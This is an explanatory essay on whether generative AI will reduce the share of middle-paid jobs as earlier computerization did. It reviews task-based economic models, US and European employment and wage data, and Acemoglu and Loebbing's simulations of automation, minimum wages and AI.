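# Whether AI Automation Repeats the Job Polarization of Earlier Computerization

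## What job polarization is and how to tell whether AI repeats it

Job polarization is a shift in the share of employment from middle-paid occupations to low-paid and high-paid ones. It occurred in many rich countries from about 1980. Economists commonly link it to computers, which took over work that middle-paid clerks and factory workers used to do. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, can do some of that work and much that earlier computers could not. Without an exact description of the earlier pattern, it is hard to judge whether generative AI will reduce the share of middle-paid jobs again or affect jobs and pay differently.

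### Tasks, occupations and pay

A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as reconciling an account or fitting a door. An occupation is a set of tasks. A bookkeeper reconciles accounts but also chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner, so a machine that reconciles accounts does not necessarily replace the bookkeeper. Tasks differ in the skill they require, and pay tends to rise with skill. Skill is hard to observe, so economists usually estimate it from years of schooling or an occupation's typical wage.

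The wage distribution ranks all workers from the lowest hourly wage to the highest. The worker a tenth of the way up earns the 10th-percentile wage, and the worker halfway up earns the median. The 90–10 ratio, a common measure of inequality, is the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage. It equals the 90–50 ratio, which compares the top with the middle, multiplied by the 50–10 ratio, which compares the middle with the bottom.

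Polarization can refer to employment or wages. Employment polarization means the employment shares of low-wage and high-wage occupations grow while the middle-wage share shrinks. Wage polarization means wages in the middle of the distribution fall relative to those at both the bottom and the top, so the 90–50 ratio rises and the 50–10 ratio falls.

Employment polarization and wage polarization can each occur without the other. Suppose low-paid occupations pay $10 an hour, middle-paid ones $20 and high-paid ones $40, and the three groups employ 30, 40 and 30 percent of workers. If the shares later become 35, 28 and 37 percent, employment has polarized. But if pay within each group has not changed, the worker at the 10th percentile still earns $10, the median worker $20 and the worker at the 90th percentile $40, so the wage ratios are the same. Suppose instead that the shares stay at 30, 40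 and 30 percent while pay moves to $11, $20 and $44. The 50–10 ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8 and the 90–50 ratio rises from 2 to 2.2. Wages have polarized although employment shares have not changed, which could happen if demand for middle-paid work lagged and the people doing it could not easily move to other occupations. The 90–10 ratio remains 4, so it does not show this change.

Employment can polarize without wages doing the same, as happened in Britain. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) found that employment grew at both ends of the pay scale between 1975 and 1999, yet wages in the worst jobs fell relative to those in middling ones. In the published version, Goos and Manning (2007) attributed one-third of the rise in the gap between middle and bottom wages, and half of the rise in the gap between top and middle wages, to the changing mix of jobs.

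### Reading the chart of employment change

The usual way to show employment polarization is a chart. Economists rank occupations by their typical wage at the start of a period, sort them into groups from lowest-paid to highest-paid, and plot how much each group's share of employment changed. The example above gives three points, at +5, −12 and +7 percentage points, which trace a U. Other histories would leave other shapes:

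| What happened | Low / middle / high share after (start: 30/40/30) | Change in points | Shape from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 35 / 28 / 37 | +5, −12, +7 | U |
| Upgrading | 24 / 38 / 38 | −6, −2, +8 | Steady climb |
| Losses at the top | 33 / 45 / 22 | +3, +5, −8 | Above zero, then a drop |
| Losses at the bottom | 20 / 45 / 35 | −10, +5, +5 | A deep low, then above zero |

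Upgrading and losses at the bottom are easy to confuse because the low-paid share falls in both. The difference is that the middle-paid share falls under upgrading, as the high-paid share grows, but rises under losses at the bottom.

With hundreds of occupations the eye is not a reliable judge of shape, so Goos and Manning also fitted a curve,

$$\Delta n_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 w_j + \beta_2 w_j^2,$$

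where $\Delta n_j$ is the change in the logarithm of employment in job $j$ and $w_j$ is the logarithm of its median wage at the start. A U requires a negative $\beta_1$ and a positive $\beta_2$. It also requires that a fair number of people work in jobs to the left of the curve's lowest point; otherwise the downward arm is an artifact of the formula. In Britain they did. The U survived when Goos and Manning counted hours instead of heads, which matters because many low-paid jobs are part-time, and when they ranked jobs by their wages at the end of the period. The right arm was taller than the left, closer to a J.

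A chart of shares leaves out the total number of jobs. If the example economy grew from 100 workers to 150, a 28 percent middle share would be 42 workers, two more than at the start. Shares can therefore polarize without the middle losing any jobs. A group's share can also grow while the group loses jobs, if the other groups shrink faster.

### The race between education and technology

Before economists paid much attention to middle-wage jobs, they usually explained rising inequality by skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) traces the framework to a 1974 work by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. In this framework, technology keeps increasing the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges keep increasing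 the supply. The college wage premium (the pay of college graduates relative to high school graduates) falls when supply grows faster than demand and rises when it grows more slowly.

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, put numbers on this with survey data on about 1.4 million American workers. Their estimated equation was

$$\log\frac{w_C}{w_H} = -0.709\,\log\frac{x_C}{x_H} + 0.033\,t + \text{constant},$$

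where $w_C/w_H$ is the college wage relative to the high school wage, $x_C/x_H$ is the relative supply of the two kinds of labor, and $t$ counts years. The first coefficient implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.41 (1 divided by 0.709), a measure of how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other when relative pay changes. The 0.033 stands for demand, which pushes the premium up by roughly 3.3 percent a year. Dividing 0.033 by 0.709 gives the pace at which supply has to grow just to hold the premium still, about 4.7 percent a year. Actual growth averaged 4.5 percent, but unevenly. It was faster in the 1970s, when the pay ratio for workers in their first five years fell from 1.61 (in 1969) to 1.44 (in 1979), and slower in the 1980s, when the ratio climbed to 1.82 by 1987.

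Katz and Murphy were themselves "somewhat skeptical" of their elasticity estimate because it came from only 25 yearly observations. The time trend is also an imperfect measure of technological change, since it absorbs anything else that raised demand for graduates. Still, the framework held up over a much longer period. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, applied it to 1915–2005 and found that a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers the premium by about 6 percent. After 1980 the growth of that supply slowed from 3.77 to 2 percent a year. They calculated that the premium would have fallen if supply had kept growing at its earlier pace, and they attributed the premium's rise more to slow growth in schooling than to fast technological change.

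The framework explains recent decades less well. Katz (2025) estimates in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. The college premium has been flat since 2015, and the model overpredicts it in the 2020s.

Its more basic limitation here is that it contains only two kinds of workers, so demand can shift only from the less educated to the more educated. On the chart, this would appear as employment growth that rises steadily with the wage, the upgrading pattern. Such a shift doesn't explain why the number of shelf fillers would grow while the number of bookkeepers fell. A shortage of schooling doesn't explain the growth of low-wage jobs in Britain either, because Goos and Manning found that educational attainment rose fast even among workers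 in the worst jobs. One possibility they raised is that some educated workers had been forced down into these jobs.

Goos and Manning preferred a hypothesis from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 had shifted attention from workers' degrees to the tasks they do. A routine task, manual or cognitive, follows rules explicit enough to be programmed. Routine-biased technological change replaces labor in such tasks, whatever the jobs pay. If the tasks are concentrated in middle-wage jobs, employment in those jobs shrinks. This hypothesis fits the British employment figures better, but the wage figures are harder to explain. If demand was shifting from middle-wage to low-wage jobs, pay in the low-wage jobs should have gained on pay in the middle, but it fell further behind. Goos and Manning also thought that part of the growth in low-wage service work had an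 older cause, because productivity rose faster in manufacturing than in services and services therefore needed a growing share of the workforce. A U-shaped pattern of job growth across the wage distribution is therefore weak evidence about technology on its own.

### Four tests for AI

Comparing AI with earlier computerization therefore means asking four questions: which tasks the technology automates, where the workers who do those tasks fall in the wage distribution, where employment grows and shrinks, and how relative wages change. AI may resemble earlier computerization on some of these questions and differ on others. For example, it could also polarize employment by shrinking middle-paid work, but do so by automating tasks that earlier computers couldn't handle.

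AI differs from earlier computerization in the tasks it can automate. Conventional software needs explicit instructions, as Katz noted in the slides for his 2025 talk, while machine learning infers its instructions from examples and so can automate non-routine tasks such as writing emails or analyzing data. But AI does not necessarily replace workers in the tasks it can do. Under automation, a machine or program does a task that a worker did before. Under augmentation, the worker still does the task, and the tool makes the worker more productive. Under simplification, the tool lowers the skill the task requires, so that less skilled people can do it. Many studies measure only exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and high exposure is compatible with any of the three.

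Routine work, the kind exposed to earlier computerization, was fairly clearly most common among middle-paid workers. Using American data, Goos and Manning split workers into thirds by the pay of their occupations. In the middle third, 63 percent were in jobs with above-average demands for routine cognitive work and 58 percent in jobs with above-average demands for routine manual work, more than in either other third. Exposure to AI is greatest in higher-level occupations. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks British jobs by exposure to generative AI and puts higher managerial, professional and technical workers at the 69th percentile on average, against the 14th for operatives, elementary and customer service occupations. But a group that combines lower managers, associate professionals and clerical workers is close to the top, at the 65th. Clerical workers were also exposed to earlier computerization.

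Exposure also leaves out cost. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, argue that firms automated middle-paid work partly because it was the most profitable to automate. In the earlier example with wages of $10, $20 and $40, if a machine can do low-paid and middle-paid work for the equivalent of $12 an hour but cannot do high-paid work, a firm will replace the $20 worker and keep the $10 one. If the machine's cost falls to $8, or a minimum wage raises the lowest pay to $13, the firm will replace the lowest-paid worker too. In their model, this spread of automation to low-paid work reverses polarization and hurts the lowest-skilled workers most. When they simulated AI as better machine performance in tasks that people still do, low-skill workers lost and the highest-skill workers gained. That would come closest to losses at the bottom, the opposite of what exposure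 scores alone might suggest. Loebbing, interviewed for LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), called the AI simulation more speculative than the paper's others, and its result depends heavily on what AI turns out to be good at.

The employment test uses the chart, with occupations ranked by their pay before generative AI came into wide use in late 2022. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the US labor market is no longer polarizing, with low-paid and middle-paid employment declining and highly paid employment growing. They describe strong polarization in 2000–2010, much less in 2010–2016 and none since, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024). The US chart had therefore changed from a U to an upward slope well before ChatGPT. An upward slope after 2022 would continue that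 trend and provide little evidence about AI's effect, whereas a new U, or a drop at the high-paid end, would be a break from it.

A test of wage polarization should measure the 90–50 and 50–10 ratios separately, for the reason the $11, $20 and $44 example showed. It should also account for changes in who holds the jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that average real hourly earnings in AI-exposed US occupations rose by 1.94 log points, or about 2 percent. After controls for workers' characteristics, the change was −0.09 log points, indistinguishable from zero. The average rose because the mix of workers in those occupations changed, not because a given type of worker earned more.

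## Why computers replaced middle-wage tasks

Goos and Manning took their explanation of British job growth from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Its theory uses what computers can do to predict how pay and people's choice of job will change as computers get cheaper. It accounts well for the decline of routine work. It explains less about why low-paid service jobs grew, or why machines displaced middle-paid workers before low-paid ones, and economists needed further models for both.

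### Work that follows rules

A computer carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, but only if they cover every situation that arises. Autor and colleagues trace this principle to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. By 2003 the real price of computing power had fallen more than a trillionfold, but somebody still had to be able to write down the rules.

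Nobody can state the rules people follow in many everyday tasks. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled check, yet in 2003 no programmer could state the rules for doing either, so Autor and colleagues classed both as nonroutine. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to whether it is routine. What counts as routine also depends on the technology of the day, since machines now do both tasks.

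Crossing routine and nonroutine with manual and cognitive work gives four kinds of task, and computers affect them differently:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, handling cash, connecting calls: computers replace workers | Legal research, management, persuasion: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Moving windshields into place on an assembly line: machines replace workers | Cleaning, driving in traffic: computers have little effect either way |

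A machine can replace a worker without copying everything the worker does. Cash machines could not verify a signature or chat with a customer, but they took over much of bank tellers' work. Employers can also rearrange the workplace so that a task no longer needs human flexibility. A robot that could not work in a cluttered workshop can do the same job on an assembly line where every part arrives in the same position.

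Machines had replaced repetitive manual labor since the Industrial Revolution, and computers extended this to repetitive office work. Nineteenth-century technology had increased the amount of information firms had to process, so they hired clerks to process it. Computers increased the amount again, but they could also do the processing. They helped people whose work used the results. A lawyer who can search past cases more easily does better research, and a manager with up-to-date sales figures makes better decisions.

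### What a cheaper computer does to pay

Autor and colleagues expressed this in a model with two kinds of task. Output $Q$ is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta},$$

where $L_R$ is routine labor, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labor and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The plus sign makes computers and routine workers perfect substitutes, because a unit of one does exactly what a unit of the other does. The multiplication makes routine and nonroutine work complements: the more routine input a firm has, the more an extra hour of nonroutine work produces.

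The price of a unit of computer capital, $\rho$, falls over time for reasons outside the model. No employer will pay a person more than $\rho$ for work that a computer does equally well, so the routine wage equals the computer price, $w_R = \rho$, and falls with it. As computers get cheaper, firms use more routine input, which makes nonroutine workers more productive and raises their wage, $w_N$. When $\rho$ falls by 1 percent, the ratio $w_N/w_R$ rises by about $1/\beta$ percent.

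If $\beta = 0.5$ and a unit of either kind of work initially pays $20, halving the computer price lowers the routine wage to $10. Firms then use four times as much routine input per unit of nonroutine work, and the nonroutine wage doubles to $40.

Workers then choose the kind of work that pays them more. A worker might be able to supply either one unit of routine work or 0.3 units of nonroutine work in an hour. At the old prices, this worker would earn $20 from routine work or $6 from nonroutine work. At the new prices, routine work pays $10 and nonroutine work pays $12, so the worker switches but earns 40 percent less than before. Someone who can supply only 0.2 units of nonroutine work would earn $8 by switching, so that worker stays and loses half. The economy uses more routine input than before, though fewer people supply it, because computers provide the whole increase and replace the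 work of those who left.

Demand for graduates rises because educated workers tend to have an advantage in nonroutine work. The "race between education and technology" account assumes this rise, whereas here it follows from what computers do. Assuming perfect substitution makes the wage losses extreme, but the argument requires only that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones.

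The model also implies that industries with the most routine work have the most to gain from computers and should buy the most. To test this, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They calculated the routine share of the work in 140 industries in 1960, before computers were common, and compared it with computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer adoption. The relationship is clear, but routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

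The timing also fits, since routine work increased in the 1960s and then declined. On a scale where each measure averaged 50 in 1960, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998, and routine manual work fell by 4.3. Nonroutine analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. The same shifts occurred among workers with the same level of education, so the growing number of graduates can't be the main explanation. The measures are crude, however. Autor and colleagues used finger dexterity to represent routine manual work, though surgeons need it too. The dictionary's examiners had also sampled few service jobs.

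Nonroutine manual work doesn't fit the U-shaped pattern of job growth. By this measure it declined in every decade, although more slowly after the 1960s. Autor and colleagues left it out of their equation because they thought computers neither replaced it nor helped it much. Their model therefore predicts fewer bookkeepers and more managers, but doesn't account for an increase in cleaners and care aides. Routine work was in the middle of the pay scale because the jobs in which it was common happened to pay middle wages, which the model doesn't explain either.

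### Why displaced workers moved into personal services

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn added service jobs, which had been missing from the explanation. They meant jobs that involve helping or caring for other people, such as cooking, cleaning, guarding, cutting hair and looking after children or patients. These jobs require little formal training, but they need dexterity, physical presence and ordinary conversation, which were hard to program. A former machine operator or filing clerk without a degree could move into one far more easily than into management.

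That explains why displaced workers were available for service jobs, but there also had to be demand for those services. In Autor and Dorn's model, firms make goods with computers, routine workers and graduates, while services need only manual labor. Cheaper computers make goods cheaper, but people keep buying services such as haircuts because goods are poor substitutes for them. If goods were close substitutes, people would buy more goods and fewer services, and workers would move back into goods production.

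Suppose a town has 100 workers without degrees, of whom 80 make goods and 20 provide services, and each produces one unit. Its residents always want four units of goods for every unit of services. If computers double what each goods worker can make, but services such as haircuts take as long as before, the town needs about 67 workers in goods and 33 in services to keep that ratio. It consumes more of both, and a larger share of its people work in services. This is the older cause of service growth that Goos and Manning suspected, and here computers cause the uneven productivity growth.

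Roughly, workers move into services when computers replace routine labor more easily than consumers replace services with goods. Consistent with this mechanism, Autor and Dorn found that local labor markets in the United States that started with more routine work adopted more computers and later had more growth in low-skilled service jobs. Their model also predicts that service pay will gain on routine pay, so the British wage figures are a problem for it too.

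### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In 2011 Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* proposed a more general model, in which firms choose a worker or machine for each task by comparing the cost per unit of output. Suppose a clerk costs twice as much per hour as a shelf filler, stocks shelves 1.2 times as fast and processes invoices three times as fast. Stocking a shelf then costs about 1.7 times as much if the clerk does it, but processing an invoice costs only two-thirds as much. So the firm gives the invoices to the clerk and the shelves to the shelf filler, even though the clerk is faster at both. Economists call this comparative advantage. By the same comparison, a machine takes over a task when it can do the work at the lowest cost.

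Once a machine processes a firm's invoices, the firm no longer needs a clerk to do it. This loss of demand for the clerk's work is called the displacement effect. It can also lower other workers' pay, because displaced clerks compete with them for jobs. If enough former clerks apply to stock shelves, for example, the pay of shelf stockers can fall. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) includes these ripple effects in a framework with many groups of workers and many industries.

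The productivity effect works against displacement. Automation lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still perform. A firm that saves money by automating its invoices can lower its prices and sell more, and it may then need more drivers and sales staff. Whether a particular worker's wage falls depends on which effect is larger for that worker.

Acemoglu and Loebbing show why displacement can outweigh productivity gains early on. In their model, a small fall in the cost of machines raises productivity by roughly the percentage fall multiplied by the machines' share of income. Equipment and software received about 16 percent of US income in 1980, so a 10 percent fall in their cost would have raised productivity by only about 1.6 percent. A worker competing directly with the machines would have had to find other tasks or accept a wage cut of about 10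 percent. As machines take over more tasks, each further fall in cost applies to a larger part of the economy and raises productivity more, until every group may gain.

The average wage always rises in this model, even when some wages fall. That result depends on competitive markets and on firms being able to buy any number of machines at the same price. If machines become more expensive as firms buy more of them, workers do worse.

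Technology also creates new tasks. Computers, for example, created work for programmers and database administrators. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting increase in labor demand the reinstatement effect. Automation alone can reduce demand for labor, but in their framework new tasks always increase both that demand and labor's share of income. They attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Rapid automation has not always coincided with falling pay for less educated workers. Acemoglu and Loebbing point out that machines also spread quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when wages rose robustly for every demographic group.

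### Why firms automated the middle first

Acemoglu and Autor's model divides workers into three groups, and jobs polarize because machines replace the middle group. The model doesn't explain why machines replace that group first. The usual explanation was that routine tasks were easy to program and middle-paid workers did most of them. Acemoglu and Loebbing added a financial reason to this technical one in their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

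Suppose three tasks pay $12, $25 and $60 an hour, and a machine could do the same work for $13, $18 and $90. A firm saves $7 an hour by automating the middle task and would lose money on either of the others. The low-paid worker is cheaper than the machine, and the high-paid task is so complex that a machine for it costs more than the expert. What happens next depends on which machine costs fall:

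| | Low-paid task | Middle-paid task | High-paid task | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $12 | $25 | $60 | |
| Machine cost at the start | $13 | $18 | $90 | Middle |
| All machine costs 30 percent lower | $9.10 | $12.60 | $63 | Low and middle |
| Costs fall only for harder tasks | $13 | $10 | $45 | Middle and high |

After the uniform cut in costs, automation takes over the $12 job, while the expert keeps the $60 job by a margin of $3. If costs fall only for the harder tasks, the expert loses the work and the lowest-paid worker keeps theirs. Automation can therefore displace either worker, depending on which tasks' costs fall.

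The example holds wages fixed. In reality, the person in the $12 job could keep it by accepting less than $9.10, and competition from displaced middle-paid workers would push pay down. In their main model, Acemoglu and Loebbing let wages adjust this way until everyone has work, so automation harms workers through lower pay rather than unemployment.

They place tasks on a scale from simple to complex and workers on a scale from less to more skilled. Skilled workers have a comparative advantage in complex tasks. Machines take over a single unbroken stretch of the task scale, and when people remain on both sides of it Acemoglu and Loebbing speak of interior automation. The least skilled workers keep the simplest task if

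$$\frac{w_0}{\psi_0} < \frac{1/q}{\psi_k},$$

where $w_0$ is their wage, $\psi_0$ is their output in that task, $1/q$ is the cost of a unit of capital and $\psi_k$ is the capital's output in the same task. The left side is the cost of having a person produce one unit, and the right side is the cost of having a machine do it. The inequality can hold because machines are bad at the task, which is the point Polanyi's remark supports, or because the wage is low. The two explanations are compatible, but the second implies that a pay rise at the bottom could set off automation even if the technology stayed the same.

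Some evidence supports that implication. When the United States ended the Bracero program, which had brought in Mexican farmworkers, about half a million workers could no longer come. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite a 2018 study by Clemens, Lewis and Postel, which found that farms replaced these workers with machinery. They also cite work by Hémous and colleagues, who used patent data to link higher pay for low-skilled workers to more innovation in automation.

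As machines get cheaper, the range of automated tasks grows in both directions and workers crowd into the tasks at either end, which is employment polarization. Displaced workers can move up as well as down. Some German manufacturers, for example, retrained blue-collar workers for more demanding technical tasks after installing robots. Relative pay falls most for workers whose tasks lie next to the automated range and less for those further away in either direction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that an automatic machine was "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and that people could compete with it only on the same terms. In this model, his warning holds only for some workers. Pay is certain to fall for those whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machine's.

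Acemoglu and Loebbing then fitted the model to the United States, where the cost of equipment and software fell by 79 percent between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo had already estimated how automation changed pay over that period, and found that pay suffered most around the 30th percentile, well below the median. Automation narrowed the gap between the 30th and 10th percentiles by about 2 percent and widened the gap between the 50th and 30th by about 3 percent. The lowest-paid workers therefore fell slightly further behind the median, with the 50–10 ratio rising by about 1 percent, while the 90–50 ratio rose by about 17 percent.

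The model reproduces these figures closely, but Acemoglu and Loebbing chose six of its parameters to match seven such numbers, so the close fit is weaker evidence for their explanation. It shows that the explanation could produce the American pattern, but it cannot separate the effect of low wages at the bottom from the effect of tasks that were hard to program. In the model, automation also raises the median wage by about 35 percent, whereas the estimated change is close to zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing attribute most of this difference to what they call deepening, meaning that machines get better or cheaper at tasks they already perform. Their model includes deepening, but the estimates exclude it.

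### Simulating a higher minimum wage and AI

Acemoglu and Loebbing simulated how automation would respond if the minimum wage rose from $10.35, the average across US states in 2022, to $16.10, the level in Washington, DC. In the simulation, pay at the bottom rises by up to 10 percent for those who keep their jobs. But firms automate the simplest tasks, and employment falls by about 10 percent, entirely among the least skilled. Output therefore falls, which reduces demand for other workers and lowers pay at the top by up to 5 percent.

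The size of the job loss depends heavily on the model's assumption that the labor market is competitive. If employers have enough power to hold pay below what a worker produces, a higher minimum wage can raise pay with fewer job losses. Loebbing said in the LMU Munich interview that policymakers should take firms' incentive to automate into account, but that the result does not make minimum wages bad policy.

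A shortage of low-skilled workers has a similar but milder effect. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulated a loss of low-skilled workers that reduced total labor supply by 3 percent, as strict immigration limits might. Low-skilled pay rose by about 3 percent, pay at the top fell by slightly more than 1 percent, and firms again automated the simplest work.

Acemoglu and Loebbing ran two simulations of future technology. In the first, the cost of machines falls by another 79 percent from its 2016 level. Jobs and wages polarize again, but automation moves further down the pay scale than it did after 1980, and inequality rises by more. In the second, which represents AI, machines improve little in tasks that are already automated, such as clerical processing, welding and painting, and much more in the simpler and more complex tasks on either side. In the table, the $13 and the $90 would fall while the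 $18 stayed the same. They set the size of the improvement so that both simulations add the same amount to output after subtracting the cost of machines.

Low-paid workers do worse under AI than under the uniform fall in costs, and the highest-paid do better. One reason is that machines take over more of the simple tasks. Another is that AI brings less deepening, and deepening helps all workers because it raises output without displacing anyone new. Employment and wages still polarize in the published AI simulation, so the lowest-paid do not lose most. Loebbing went further in the interview and described a possible outcome in which the less a worker earns, the higher the risk of displacement.

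Acemoglu and Loebbing describe their whole quantitative analysis as preliminary, and the AI simulation as more speculative than the others. They stress that nobody knows which tasks AI will affect or by how much. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would automate or greatly speed up less than 5 percent of the economy within ten years, but other forecasts were far higher.

The losses at the bottom come largely from Acemoglu and Loebbing's assumption that machines get better at simple tasks as well as complex ones. Their single scale of complexity does not distinguish simple office work, such as data entry, which a language model can do, from simple physical work, such as cleaning a hospital ward, which it cannot. If AI mostly lowers the cost of complex cognitive work, the last row of the table is the better guide, and high-paid tasks are at risk while many low-paid ones are not.

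The theory also allows sufficiently cheap capital to take over all tasks above some level of complexity, if even the most skilled workers have a greater advantage over machines in simple tasks than in complex ones. The fitted model rules this out for a general fall in machine costs, but it is based on figures for machines from 1980 to 2016, which were weakest at complex work.

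## What happened to jobs and wages after 1980

In the United States, jobs and pay grew fastest at the top of the pay scale and slowest at the bottom during the 1980s. In the 1990s, employment shifted toward both ends, and low pay stopped falling behind. Western Europe also lost middle-paid jobs, though in several countries low-paid jobs did not grow. Economists still disagree about how much of this computers caused, and some doubt that American employment polarized at all before 2002.

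### The United States in the 1980s and 1990s

Autor, Katz and Kearney, in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (2006), measured hourly pay with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Between 1979 and 1987, inequality grew in both halves of the wage distribution, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th rose by 21 log points, or about 23 percent. After 1987, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median kept rising steadily, but the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile stopped rising and by 2004 had fallen by about 4 percent.

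American wages polarized only from about 1988, and unevenly. From 1973 to 1988, wage growth increased almost linearly from the lowest-paid workers to the highest-paid. From 1988 to 2004, pay in the bottom quarter grew faster than pay in the middle half, and pay in the top quarter grew fastest. Low-paid workers' 4 percent gain relative to the median was small compared with what they had lost in the 1980s. The change of direction after 1988 appears for men and women separately, in the weekly pay of full-time workers, and after adjusting for the changing makeup of the workforce.

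To measure changes in employment, Autor and colleagues ranked occupations by their workers' average schooling in 1980 and compared each occupation's share of total hours worked across three censuses. In the 1980s, the occupations with the least schooling lost share, and growth rose almost steadily with schooling, which is the upgrading pattern. In the 1990s, growth was U-shaped, fastest at the top, slowest in the middle and modest at the bottom. Ranking occupations by median wage gave the same two patterns.

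Employment and pay moved together in both the 1980s and the 1990s, which Autor and colleagues treat as their main evidence that demand was changing. If low-paid jobs had grown in the 1990s only because more people were looking for them, pay in those jobs should have fallen relative to pay in middle-wage jobs. In the United States it rose slightly, but in Britain it fell.

The theory has trouble explaining why the lowest-paid workers lost most in the 1980s, when firms were already buying computers. Autor and colleagues answer that clerks and machine operators who lose routine work at first move into low-paid manual jobs and hold down pay there. Once machines do all the routine work, no more workers are displaced, and cheaper computers then raise pay at the bottom as well as the top. This could explain the wages but not the employment figures, because an influx of displaced workers should have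 raised the lowest-paid jobs' share of employment in the 1980s, and that share fell. Machines also had not taken over all routine work by the 1990s, when offices still employed millions of clerks.

### Comparing places and groups of workers

National figures cover too few decades to separate the effects of computers from those of everything else that changed. In their 2013 study of service jobs, Autor and Dorn compared places instead. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most residents also work. For each zone, they calculated the share of workers in 1980 who held routine jobs, meaning those in the top third on an index of routine tasks.

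Zones with a higher routine share gained more service jobs, and their pay grew faster at both ends of the distribution than in the middle. College graduates also moved to those zones. A zone's routine share in 1980 might reflect a temporary local boom, so Autor and Dorn also predicted it from the zone's industries in 1950, before employers had computers, and found similar results.

Nearly all of the growth in low-paid employment came from service jobs, rather than from low-paid work in general. Between 1980 and 2005, the share of working hours that Americans without a college education spent in service jobs rose by more than half, and real hourly pay in those jobs rose by about 12 percent. When Autor and Dorn held service employment at its 1980 level in a simulation, the rise at the low-paid end of the U-shaped US chart almost vanished.

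In a 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate depends on how much they think automation reduced labor's share of an industry's income, and on how heavily the group had specialized in that industry's routine jobs. Men who did routine work in a car plant therefore score higher than people who did equally routine work in an industry that automated little.

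Groups with higher scores had slower wage growth, and this relationship accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over the period, meaning the differences in average pay between the 500 groups. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for falling union membership and the growing market power of firms. The figure leaves out the gaps that opened between people of the same age, sex and education, which were also large. The result is better evidence that automation raised inequality than that it polarized wages, because the lowest-paid fell slightly further behind the median.

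### Europe

Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, extended the British exercise to 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. They ranked 21 broad occupations by average pay across Europe and grouped them into four low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid occupations. In the average country, the middling group accounted for about 47 percent of hours worked in 1993 and lost about 9 percentage points by 2010, while the high-paid group gained about 5.6 points and the low-paid group about 3.7. Year-by-year data showed the groups diverging fairly steadily, so a recession at either end of the period does not explain the result.

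Sociologists who study Europe often find upgrading, a shift toward better jobs, rather than polarization. In *The Polarization Myth*, Oesch and Piccitto (2019) followed Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015 and ranked occupations by earnings, education, prestige and job satisfaction. Germany, Spain and Sweden upgraded on every ranking. The United Kingdom polarized when jobs were ranked by earnings but upgraded on the other three measures. Clerical and production jobs declined in all four countries, so researchers on both sides agree about which jobs were disappearing but disagree about whether those jobs were in the middle.

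An assembler in a unionized plant may need little schooling and still earn a middling wage, so losing such jobs thins out the middle of a pay ranking but the bottom of an education ranking. Many childcare workers and nursing assistants have more training than their pay suggests. Pay is the right ranking for finding where in the pay distribution jobs grow and shrink, but a U shape on a pay chart does not show that machines replaced middling *skill*. The American chart is stronger evidence of that than the British one because in the 1990s it was U-shaped under both rankings.

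Oesch and Piccitto also criticize economists for never explaining why routine work would be in the middle of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Loebbing's model offers a possible answer, in which firms automate work that is expensive for what it involves, such as well-paid assembly jobs.

Some of the disagreement concerns which workers to include. Goos and colleagues left out farmworkers, teachers, senior officials and several industries, mostly because the data looked unreliable. Farm work is badly paid and shrinking, so leaving it out makes growth in low-paid employment look stronger, although they report much the same results when they include the missing occupations. Oesch and Piccitto kept those workers but dropped anyone who worked fewer than 20 hours a week. Many of the worst-paid jobs are short part-time ones, so dropping them makes growth in low-paid employment look weaker.

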